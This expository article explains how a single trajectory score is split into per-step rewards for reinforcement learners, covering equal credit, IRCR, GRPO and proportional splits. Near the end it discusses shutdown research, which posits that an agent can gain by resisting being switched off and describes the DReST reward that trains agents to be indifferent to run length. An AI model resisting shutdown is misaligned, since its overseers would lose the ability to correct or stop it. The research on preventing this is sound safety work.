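# Splitting a whole-trajectory score into per-step rewards in reinforcement learning

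## Trajectory scores and learners that need a reward at every step

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a web browser, and receives numbers called rewards. Training changes its behaviour to increase its total reward on average. Most standard algorithms need a reward after every action, and that reward must depend only on the situation the agent was in and what it did there.

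Many goals can be scored only at the end of a trajectory. A chemist can test a molecule only once it is complete, and an examiner marks a long task when the candidate hands it in. To train a learner that needs a reward at every step, we have to turn that single score into per-step rewards. A rule that does this is a split, also called "reward redistribution" or "return decomposition". Researchers have proposed several splits, though some prefer to give the agent a memory instead. The splits differ in whether an agent trained on the step rewards still ends up maximising the original score, and in whether it learns any faster with them.

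### How a learner uses step rewards

At each step t the agent is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory, and the rewards along the way add up to the return. What the agent still has to collect from step t onward is the reward-to-go, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

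G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favors reaching rewards sooner. For episodes of fixed length, γ can be 1, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This lets an agent pool its experiences of a state into one estimate, however it got there, because the route doesn't affect what comes next. An algorithm that relies on this assumption, at least for the rewards, is a Markov learner.

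Q-learning is the classic case. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action: a guess at the reward-to-go after taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it nudges one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η is a small learning rate. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state. Using a later estimate to update an earlier one is called temporal difference (TD) learning. The trained agent takes whichever action has the highest Q.

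Policy gradient methods can do without such a table. They adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly, in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) · G_t ]

where J is the expected return and E stands for the average over trajectories. The term ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is the change in parameters that makes action a_t more likely, and G_t sets how hard to push. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimisation lesson of its Spinning Up course, starts from a cruder formula, with the whole return in the place of G_t, and then throws out the rewards that came before each action. An action cannot change what the agent has already earned, so those terms average to zero and only add noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the cruder version "causally coarse" for the same reason. Both formulas point the same way on average; the one with the reward-to-go needs fewer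 trajectories to find it.

### Goals that depend on the history

A designer may care about something that can be determined only once the trajectory is finished. The finished trajectory gets a single score, F, which the designer wants to be high on average. The objective is non-Markovian when F depends on information about the history that the current state does not record.

*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistive robot that earns 100 points if the person in its care takes their daily medicine after eating lunch. If the robot's state when the person takes the pill includes the pill but nothing about lunch, the state isn't enough to determine whether the robot has earned the points.

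In finance, the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio is its average gain divided by the standard deviation of its gains, so it favors steady growth. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a leading example of a score that is not a sum. After gains of 1% and 3%, the ratio is 2. A third gain of 8% lowers it to about 1.4, because the standard deviation nearly triples while the average doubles. After gains of 7% and 9%, the ratio is 8, and the same 8% gain raises it to about 9.8. No fixed reward for an 8% gain can therefore be right in both histories. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had to transform the objective before they could apply the standard methods.

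Some trajectory scores are just a pass or fail mark. *SeekJudge* (2026), on rewards for computer-use agents, compares its own scoring with two automatic judges that return only a binary verdict. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, describes a language-model agent that makes many tool calls to finish one task, only a few of which change anything relevant to the outcome. Delay and dependence on history often occur together, but a pass or fail mark can be delayed without being non-Markovian. If the examiner looks only at the final files, the last state determines the mark, but if the mark also depends on whether the agent deleted a customer's records halfway through and then restored them, the last state is not enough to determine it.

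The formal idea goes back to 1996, when *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, defined a decision process whose reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. In their example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand. They noted that dynamic programming, which underlies Q-learning and builds the best plan out of the best plans for its later parts, no longer applies to such a process. The agent's policy may also have to map histories to actions, which leaves a far larger space to search. Their remedy was to expand the state to include the relevant history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of reward and also lets the next observation depend on the entire history.

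In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that with an arbitrary F, an agent may in the worst case have to try every possible trajectory. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with length, and twenty yes-or-no choices already produce more than a million. In practice F nearly always has some structure to exploit, and much of the difference between methods is in what structure they assume.

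### An agent that visits two rooms

We can compare the methods on a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent makes two visits, each to room A or room B. The first visit to A is worth 3, the first visit to B is worth 2, and repeat visits are worth nothing. The agent can't observe where it has been or which visit it is on, so both visits look identical to it. A memoryless policy, which acts on the current observation alone, is therefore fully described by the probability p of choosing A.

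| Rooms visited | Score F | Probability | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | p² | 0.36 |
| A, B | 5 | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |
| B, A | 5 | (1 − p)p | 0.24 |
| B, B | 2 | (1 − p)² | 0.16 |

The expected score is

3p² + 10p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = −5p² + 6p + 2

The expected score peaks at 3.8 when p = 0.6, where its slope, −10p + 6, is zero. Always choosing A scores 3 and always choosing B scores 2, so both do worse than choosing A with probability 0.6. Choosing at random helps because the agent then visits two different rooms 48% of the time, which a memoryless agent cannot do deliberately.

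An agent with memory gets 5 every time. A single bit is enough, since the agent only has to go to A, remember having been there, and then go to B. (A clock would also work, since the agent could choose A on the first visit and B on the second.) Murphy notes that, in general, policies acting on the current observation alone fall short when the observation hides part of the state. In the toy problem, lacking memory lowers the best possible score by 1.2 points, to 3.8. Any method can be measured against that score and against 3, which is what a learner gets if it settles on one fixed action, as Q-learning does.

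### Paying the whole score at the end

The obvious way to train on F is to give no reward until the last step, and then give all of F. The return is then F on every trajectory, so a policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the expected score. However, if episodes vary in length, γ has to be 1, or the learner will give up some score to finish early. A Markov learner such as Q-learning also needs a final state that contains enough of the history to determine F, at least on average. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) say explicitly that, in their setting, the states have to store what earlier actions contributed when the only reward comes at the end.

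The objection to giving the whole score F at the last step is that learning is slow. Suppose Q-learning runs on a ten-step task with no choices to make and the same F every time, and all estimates start at zero. The first episode changes only the estimate for the tenth step, the second episode reaches the ninth, and the estimate for the first action stays at zero until the tenth episode, when it barely changes. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, that estimate takes about a hundred episodes to get halfway to F. If the learner instead takes the plain average of all the targets so far (a learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit), the early zeros hold the estimate down, and getting halfway takes roughly ten thousand episodes. Each further step of delay multiplies that number by about 2.7.

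Arjona-Medina and colleagues also find that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. A constant learning rate avoids this exponential growth in a chain this simple, but when scores are random, the estimates never quite settle. Using n real rewards before relying on an estimate is another partial solution. Murphy writes that this helps carry a reward at the end back through many earlier states.

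If n extends to the end of the episode, the transport problem disappears. The learner records the score each action led to and averages these scores, which is Monte Carlo estimation. But the estimates are noisy, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe as the second half of the problem. When rewards, transitions or the policy are random, the estimate for one action has to average over everything that might happen afterwards, and the number of states that a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

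Even the two-room example shows the effect. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin at each visit. Episodes in which it chose A on the first visit score 3 or 5, averaging 4; episodes in which it chose B score 5 or 2, averaging 3.5. A is better by half a point, but the choice on the second visit, which the first does not influence, changes the score by two or three points. It takes about fifty episodes of each sort for the half-point gap to reach two standard errors, even with only one other choice adding noise. Selvakumar tests learners on a task where a decision at the first step determines a return that arrives 50 steps later.

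Policy gradient methods have the same problem. When F arrives at the end, the reward-to-go from every step is F, and the trick from OpenAI's lesson doesn't help because there are no past rewards to discard. Every action in the episode gets the same weight in the gradient, whether or not it helped. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the sample inefficiency of standard policy gradient methods to this equal weighting. Working out which actions were responsible for an outcome is the credit assignment problem, and splitting the score tries to solve part of it before the learner starts.

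### The general form of a split

Most splits fit one formula. For an episode of T steps,

r_t = w_t F, with w_1 + w_2 + … + w_T = 1

The weights may depend on the trajectory, and nothing stops some of them from being negative. Paying at the end is the case where the last weight is 1 and the others are 0. (If F happens to be 0 the formula can only hand out zeros, whereas a more general split could pay +2 at one step and −2 at another.)

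Because the weights add to one, the step rewards add up to F on every trajectory. A split with this property is sum-preserving. Arjona-Medina and colleagues build their theory on the same requirement, which they call strict return-equivalence.

A split can also be causal, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on what has happened up to that step. Suppose the agent visits A and then B, for a score of 5. Giving a reward of 3 for the first visit and 2 for the second is causal, because the first visit is worth 3 whatever comes next. Giving 2.5 for each is not, because the reward for the first visit would have been 1.5 had the agent gone back to A. Bacchus and colleagues already wanted rewards to depend only on past states, and chose a logic that can refer only to those states. Without causality, later luck affects earlier rewards, which is part of the noise that a split is meant to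 remove.

The rival answers are these:

- Equal credit gives each of the T steps F/T and makes no attempt to tell them apart.
- A proportional split starts from rewards that the steps already have and gives each step the same share of F as it has of their total.
- Learned contributions come from fitting a reward for each state and action to many scored trajectories, so that the fitted rewards add up to roughly the right scores.
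- Difference methods, of which RUDDER is the best known, predict the final score after every step and pay each step the change in the prediction.
- Adding memory puts the relevant history into the state, which in the two rooms means the one bit that lifts the best score from 3.8 to 5.

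## Giving every step the same credit

The even split gives an agent that wanders for ninety-nine steps and opens the right door on one the same reward for all hundred steps. Equal credit is almost always wrong for any single trajectory, so the case for using it depends on its effect over many trajectories.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between a useful action, which adds 1 to the score, and an idle one, which adds nothing. Trajectories with the useful action at the third step score 5.5 on average, and those with the idle action there score 4.5. The other nine steps add 4.5 to both averages, so the gap of 1 is the value of the useful action. Splitting each score evenly across the steps shrinks the gap to 0.1 but doesn't change which action looks better. The gap reaches two standard errors with about 18 trajectories of each kind, or about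 200 of each if the task has a hundred steps.

With equal credit, averaging over many trajectories can identify the useful actions without anyone specifying beforehand where they are. Any other split assumes that some steps matter more, and if that assumption is wrong, more data may not correct the error. Learning which steps matter usually takes an extra network that equal credit doesn't need, and that network's predictions are poor early in training.

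### Guidance rewards from past trajectories

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, built an algorithm on this averaging, which they call Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). They start from the usual objective, the average of F(τ) over trajectories τ that the policy π produces. Then they replace the score of each trajectory with an average over related trajectories:

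E_{τ̂ from π} [ E_{τ from M(τ̂)} [ F(τ) ] ]

Here τ̂ is a trajectory from the policy in training, and M(τ̂) is a rule for drawing trajectories related to it. If M always returns τ̂ itself, this is the original objective. Gangwani and colleagues choose a different M. It picks a step t of τ̂ with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, notes the state and action there, and draws a trajectory at random from those that an earlier policy β produced and that contain the same state-action pair. The average score of such trajectories is

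r_g(s, a) = E_β[ F(τ) | τ contains (s, a) ]

and the smoothed objective becomes

(1 − γ) · E_{τ̂ from π} [ Σ_t γ^t r_g(ŝ_t, â_t) ]

The constant in front doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is an ordinary discounted return with the "guidance reward", r_g, in place of the environment's reward, so any standard learner can maximise it. Under discounting, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps count, so (1 − γ)F is roughly an even share of the score F. The guidance reward for a state-action pair is therefore, up to a constant factor, the average of the even shares that pair has received.

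The derivation is exact for the smoothed objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy for that objective is also best for F.

In a small example from the paper, the agent chooses between a1 and a2, then between a3 and a4, and scores 3 for a1 followed by a4 and 1 for anything else. Under random play, a1 and a4 each get a guidance reward of 2, and the other two get 1. If past play follows the better trajectory with probability 0.7, the rewards for a1 and a4 rise to 2.75 while the others stay at 1. Equal credit still finds the best pair even though the score isn't additive, since a1 and a4 raise it only when chosen together.

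The tabular algorithm combines Q-learning with a list of past scores for every state-action pair:

1. At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, and sometimes a random one.
2. It looks up the list for that state and action, rescales each score in it to (F − F_min)/(F_max − F_min), and averages them. An empty list gives 0. This average is the reward in the Q-learning update.
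3. Any reward from the environment goes only into a running total for the episode.
4. When the episode ends, the agent adds the total to the list of every pair it visited and updates F_min and F_max, the lowest and highest scores so far.

The rewards therefore change during training, and the earlier policy β is in effect a mixture of all the policies so far. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 keeps them in a fixed range whatever the units of F. It also subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step, which is harmless when all episodes have the same length.

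A list for every pair is impossible when states are continuous, as with the joint angles of a robot. For these tasks, Gangwani and colleagues modify soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a Q network on steps drawn at random from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. Each entry in the buffer normally holds a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Gangwani and colleagues replace the reward with the score of the whole episode and rescale it when the learner draws the entry. Each update then uses the score of one trajectory, and the averaging happens implicitly because the network has to fit a single value to many similar entries with different scores. Their buffer holds the latest 300,000 steps plus ten high-scoring episodes. On simulated robots, this version learned faster than the same learner rewarded only at the end of each episode.

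The paper does not prove that the procedure converges and leaves the theory to future work. It compares the procedure to the cross-entropy method, which samples a population of policies, keeps the best scorers and builds the next population around them. It argues that guidance rewards are positively correlated with scores, so a policy that maximises them should tend to beat the past policies that supplied the data. It also warns that if past play gets stuck in one region, "deceptive" guidance rewards could trap the learner there, though its experiments showed no sign of this.

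### The even split in two rooms

In the two-room problem, let the agent start by choosing at random. The four trajectories AA, AB, BA and BB are then equally likely, and an even split pays 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1 per step. Room A appears in four steps, worth 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so a visit to A earns 2 on average. A visit to B earns 1.75. IRCR's rule instead averages the scores of the trajectories that contain each choice, which gives (3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.33 for A and (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4 for B. (The replay-buffer version counts AA twice, since A has two entries there, and gets 4 and 3.5, exactly double the even split.)

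A looks better under all of these rules, so a learner that always takes the better-looking action goes to A both times and scores 3. The random play it learned from averages 3.75. The comparison with the cross-entropy method suggested that the learner was unlikely to do worse than that play.

Gangwani and colleagues do assume that the agent sees the full state. If the agent could observe which rooms it had visited, the same rule would favor starting with A, by the half-point gap found earlier. It would then favor going on to B, which averages 5, over staying, which averages 3. The agent would then earn the full score of 5.

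Without that information, new data doesn't settle the matter, because the averages depend on how the agent has been playing:

| Probability of A in past play | Even split: A | Even split: B | IRCR's rule: A | IRCR's rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.15 | 4.89 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.35 | 3.36 | 4.84 |

When the agent nearly always chooses A, most of its visits to A are in AA trajectories, which score 3, while a rare visit to B is usually in a trajectory with one A and one B, which scores 5. B therefore looks better. If the learner switches to B and recomputes the credit from recent trajectories, A looks better for the same reason. The learner can switch between A and B indefinitely, averaging 3.35 when it chooses A 90% of the time and 2.55 when it chooses B 90% of the time.

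Keeping every past trajectory, as the tabular algorithm does, doesn't fix this. Suppose a learner starts with 100 random episodes, 25 of each kind, and then always chooses the room with the larger average. After 25 more episodes of AA, the average for A has fallen to 4, equal to B's, and one more puts it below B's. A single BB episode then puts A ahead again. From there the learner alternates between runs of AA and single episodes of BB, and never visits both rooms in one episode.

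Yet the even-split averages do show which way to change the policy. If past play chose A with probability p, a visit to A receives 2.5 − p on average and a visit to B receives 1 + 1.5p. The difference is 1.5 − 2.5p, a quarter of the slope of the expected score, 6 − 10p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.6, the best memoryless policy. (IRCR's averages cross slightly lower, at about 0.58.) A learner that moved p a little toward the room with the higher average, collected fresh trajectories and repeated this would settle at 0.6 and score 3.8. The greedy learner fails because it switches entirely to one room or the other.

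### Equal credit in language-model training

Policy gradient methods take such small steps, and the most familiar use of equal credit today is in a policy gradient method for language models. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes how well it did relative to the others:

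Â_i = (F_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in answer i then gets the weight Â_i. A positive weight makes all the answer's tokens more likely after training, and a negative one makes them less likely. The usual method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the value of each unfinished answer. GRPO instead uses the group average, which DeepSeekMath computed from 64 sampled answers to each question.

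*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls this equal weighting a failure of credit assignment, because if one correct step in the middle decides the answer, the filler around it gets the same reinforcement. This criticism holds for any single answer, but not for the gradient averaged over many answers.

To see why, write the expected score as a sum over trajectories, J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ)F(τ), where P(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of J is the average of F(τ)∇log P(τ). P(τ) is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on θ. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*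 sets out, this leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ F(τ) · ( ∇log π(a_1|s_1) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T) ) ]

F multiplies the whole sum, so every action gets the weight F. This doesn't assume that the actions contributed equally. F can be any score, including the one for the two rooms, and doesn't have to be a sum of step rewards or depend only on the last state. At p = 0.6, AA trajectories contribute +3.6 to the expected gradient with respect to p, mixed trajectories contribute −2.0, and BB trajectories contribute −1.6. These sum to zero, so equal credit used this way stops at the best memoryless policy.

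Updates to filler cancel in a similar way. Suppose that two phrasings of a sentence lead to the right answer equally often. Both then get the same average weight, and because their probabilities must add to one, the updates to them cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, which causes the noise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, concludes that equal credit works reasonably well for a single answer of up to about ten thousand tokens, but that the useful signal gets lost in agent runs of ten to a hundred or more turns.

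Mishra and colleagues also say that GRPO becomes biased over several turns, because it compares the total reward with the value of the starting state instead of the value of the state the agent has reached. This does distort the estimate of how good an individual action was. But the error consists of past rewards and state values that were fixed before the action, so it averages out of the gradient.

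### What normalisation and clipping change

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's weight. Subtracting a fixed number from every score would leave the average gradient unchanged, but the group mean varies with the answer's own score. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that including this score multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, without changing its direction. For a group of eight, that is a 12.5% reduction. Averaging only the other answers' scores avoids the reduction. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without the division by the standard deviation, the two ways of computing the mean give results that differ only by a constant factor.

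Dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others. When the group is large, it only changes the length of the gradient for a single prompt, and *SocialRL* (2026) puts the remaining error for finite groups at order 1/G. With a pass or fail score and a pass rate q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so a prompt that the model passes 1% of the time gets about five times the multiplier of one it passes half the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. In the limit of large groups, dividing the gradient of q by that standard deviation gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √q, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that GRPO maximises an arcsine transform of the expected score. For a single prompt, the transform has the same best policy as q, but it can change which policy is best across prompts when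 improving on one makes the model worse on another.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch of answers. GRPO compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio has moved too far in the favored direction, the token stops contributing to the gradient. Tokens in the same answer can then have different effects, but *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences aren't credit for what a turn contributed. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so clipping never affected its training, though a separate penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

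The original GRPO also divides each answer's total by its number of tokens. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that this favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

### Weighting gradients and supplying rewards

The even split and GRPO both treat all steps alike, but the even split gives each step an equal reward, which the learner then adds to later rewards to get that step's gradient weight, while GRPO assigns equal gradient weights directly.

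DeepSeekMath describes two ways to weight tokens. In the first, every token's weight is the answer's normalised score. In the second, another model scores each reasoning step, and a token's weight is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If the second method is used with the answer's single score, F, placed at each of its K steps, tokens in the first step get a weight of KF and tokens in the last step get F. A long answer with a good score then gets more total reward than a short one with the same score. Placing F/K at each step instead makes the rewards sum to F for any number of steps, but tokens in the last step still get only 1/K of the weight of those in the first.

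The type of learner matters more in the two rooms. If both actions in an AB trajectory get the gradient weight 5, the policy gradient moves toward p = 0.6. If they get step rewards of 2.5 each, Q-learning averages the rewards for A across all the trajectories in which A appeared, so it can't represent that A was worth more because B came with it. This information is lost when the Markov learner treats each reward as a property of the current state and action, not when the score is split, because the step rewards still sum to 5.

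*SeekJudge* uses equal gradient weights even though it has information about individual steps. Its judge model gives each trajectory of a computer-use agent an overall score and sorts every step into one of nine classes, worth from +0.15 for completing a sub-goal to −0.15 for a harmful mistake. The reward for the trajectory is

R = trajectory score + 2 × (average step score)

and GRPO compares R across eight attempts at the same task and applies the result to every step. If an attempt has one completed sub-goal, one harmful mistake and nothing else of note, the two step scores cancel. Should the attempt beat its group's average, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Taking the average of the step scores, and not their sum, means that an agent can't earn more by taking extra steps. A variant that also added each step's own score to its weight gave no consistent gain.

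*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses recorded demonstrations to train agents to operate phone apps, applies equal shares more selectively. It first gives every step the same trajectory reward, based on the average quality of the actions, how far the agent got and whether it finished. It then computes separate step rewards by comparing each action with the expert's and finding the first invalid one. It divides a total of 1 among the valid steps before that point according to their quality, and penalizes invalid steps. Finally, it compares the sum of these step rewards with a target for the whole trajectory and divides the difference equally among the valid steps.

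Suppose the agent takes four perfect steps and then a completely wrong one, and the target is 1.3. Leaving out a small adjustment for length, the valid steps start with 0.25 each and the wrong one with −1, which sum to 0. Splitting the gap of 1.3 equally among the valid steps adds 0.325 to each, bringing them to 0.575 and the total to the target. The rewards aren't causal, since the first step's reward depends on how far the agent gets afterwards. Zhou and colleagues report steadier training than with plain GRPO on long tasks. Their method needs to know which actions were valid, which in their experiments came from the expert demonstrations. With that information, it can first reward valid steps in proportion to their quality and then share only the remaining gap equally.

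## Splitting the score in proportion to each step's own reward

Many environments already reward the agent along the way, even though the designer's real goal depends on the whole trajectory. A game hands out coins, or a delivery robot earns points for each parcel. A proportional split uses these local rewards to divide the score:

r_t = F × c_t / (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T)

Here c_t is the local reward at step t. If three deliveries have local rewards of 1, 3 and 4, and the whole round scores 16, the split pays 2, 6 and 8. We can write the same rule as

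r_t = M × c_t, where M = F / (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T)

M is the same for every step, so the split multiplies every local reward in a trajectory by the same number, which is 2 for the deliveries.

This split is attractive because the learner keeps its local guidance about which steps were productive, while the multiplier accounts for the goal that depends on the whole trajectory. It needs no extra network, and a designer can add it to a reward that already works. It is sum-preserving whenever the local rewards don't add up to zero, but it isn't causal, because M depends on everything up to the last step.

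Since the step rewards add up to F, the local rewards affect only how F is divided among the steps. A robot that delivers twice as many parcels without raising F receives no more total reward than before.

### Missing and negative local rewards

A step with no local reward gets no direct credit, even if it decided the outcome. If the agent unlocks a door and then collects ten coins behind it, the steps that collect coins share all of F and the unlocking step gets none. A learner that counts later rewards can still discover that unlocking the door is useful, because the coins come afterwards, but it can't discover this about a decisive step that comes after the last coin.

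Local rewards of opposite sign cause a different problem. Suppose two steps have local rewards of 1.01 and −1, and F is 1. The local rewards add up to 0.01, so M is 100 and the split gives the steps 101 and −100. These still sum to 1, but a learner that averages them has to average rewards about a hundred times larger than the score. If the first local reward is 0.99 instead, the sum is negative and the split gives −99 and 100, which punishes the helpful step and rewards the harmful one. If the local rewards are exactly 1 and −1, the formula divides by zero. The rule is therefore safe only when the local rewards all have the same sign, and it needs a fallback, such as an even split, for trajectories in which they are all zero.

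### Proportional shares in two rooms

In the two-room problem, suppose each visit to A has a local reward of 3 and each visit to B has a local reward of 2. These rewards don't reflect the rule that repeat visits are worth nothing, so the multiplier has to account for it.

| Rooms visited | Score F | Multiplier | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 3, 2 |
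| B, A | 5 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| B, B | 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the mixed trajectories, the proportional split gives each visit exactly what it was worth, unlike the even split. But under random play, a visit to A receives 2.25 on average and a visit to B receives 1.5. This gap of 0.75 is three times the even split's 0.25, and it misleads a Markov learner in the same direction, toward always choosing A. It also misleads the learner sooner, since the gap reaches two standard errors after about six visits to each room, compared with about fifty for the even split, if we treat visits as independent.

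A learner that changes its policy gradually does worse too. If the learner chose A with probability p in past play, a visit to A earns 3 − 1.5p on average and a visit to B earns 1 + p. These averages are equal at p = 0.8, where the expected score is 3.6, compared with 3.8 for the even split. The local rewards add a preference for A that the score doesn't justify.

### The DReST reward

The most developed use of a trajectory-wide multiplier comes from research on shutdown. An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) try to remove that reason by training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between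 them at random. The agent should therefore choose randomly between a short run and a long one, then do as well as it can in the run it chose.

A score can make random choice strictly best only if it is computed from several runs together. If each run is scored on its own, the agent should always choose a long run when it is worth more than a short one, and any mixture of the two is equally good when they are worth the same.

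Thornley and colleagues test the idea in gridworlds, small grids of cells in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and picks up coins of different values. The run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters a cell with a shutdown-delay button, which adds more. Each run is a mini-episode, and a series of runs in the same gridworld is a meta-episode. Their reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays this for a coin of value c:

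λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, usually 0.9.
- i is the number of the current mini-episode, so i − 1 have already finished.
- a counts how many of those had the length the agent has chosen this time.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the largest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

If the agent had spread its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is the number of times it actually chose the current length before, minus this even share. Suppose there are two lengths and one earlier mini-episode. Repeating that episode's length gives an exponent of 1 − 0.5, which multiplies every coin's reward by 0.949. Switching to the other length gives 0 − 0.5, which multiplies every coin's reward by 1.054.

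If the coins in a mini-episode add up to C, the mini-episode's score is λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × C/m, and each coin gets a share of that score proportional to its share of C. (This omits the discount that Thornley and colleagues apply to later coins.) Because all the coins are positive, no coin's share can exceed the whole score, but the multiplier on C/m can still become very large. With λ at 0.9, after 63 mini-episodes of one length, the multiplier is 0.036 for another of that length and 27.6 for one of the other length. Thornley and colleagues found that combining long meta-episodes with a low λ made training unstable, even when they capped rewards at 5.

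### Why the best policy chooses at random

Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness as the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. They measure neutrality as the Shannon entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, this ranges from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses each half the time. They prove that any policy that maximises the expected DReST return over a meta-episode of more than one mini-episode has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality.

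The multiplier is always positive, so collecting more coins in a run of any given length raises the return, which proves usefulness. For neutrality, dividing by m makes every perfect run worth 1 before the multiplier is applied, whatever its length. Perfect runs of different lengths then differ in return only because of the multiplier, which is larger for whichever length the agent has used less.

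With two mini-episodes we can check this directly. Suppose the agent collects every available coin and chooses the long run with probability q. Its expected return is

1 + 0.949 × (q² + (1 − q)²) + 1.054 × 2q(1 − q)

This peaks at a return of 2.001 when q = 0.5, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length. As in the two rooms, an agent that can't deliberately vary its choices does best by randomising.

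The proof requires that the agent cannot tell the mini-episodes apart. An agent that remembered its first choice could earn 2.054 by switching every time. It would then never choose at random, so it would have a preference at every point. Memory solves the problem in the two rooms, but here it would defeat the designer's purpose, so the agent observes only its position, which coins remain and whether the button is still there.

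The need for a random policy also rules out Q-learning, which settles on one action. Thornley and colleagues considered turning its estimates into action probabilities, but wasteful moves would then also keep a noticeable chance of being chosen.

### Coins collected before the choice

Pressing the button earns no reward. The agent learns whether to press it from the rewards for the coins it collects afterward, which include the multiplier for the length it has chosen. The proof applies the multiplier and the division by m to every coin in the mini-episode, including those collected before the choice, so the rewards for those earlier coins aren't determined until the agent chooses a length.

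That is correct for the return, but many learners judge an action only by the rewards after it. Suppose the agent picks up a coin worth 1 on its way to the button. It can then reach another coin worth 1 in a short run, or press the button and reach one worth 3 in a long run, so m is 2 for the short run and 4 for the long run. A perfect run of either length is worth 1 before the multiplier. But after the choice, the short run has 1/2 of its reward remaining and the long run has 3/4, so pressing the button looks one and a half times as good as not pressing it. With λ at 0.9 and 32 mini-episodes, a policy gradient learner that counts only the later rewards of the same run would settle on pressing the button about 62% of the time. This bias is mild, since neutrality would still be 0.96. But if every coin came before the button, no reward would follow the choice, so the learner would get no training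 on it.

Making the choice late isn't a problem in itself. In one of Thornley and colleagues' gridworlds, the moves are the same until the last moment, when the agent chooses the trajectory's length, and the agents still became almost perfectly neutral. In another, the choice is spread over many moves, and the reward makes the overall odds roughly even without requiring even odds at any one cell.

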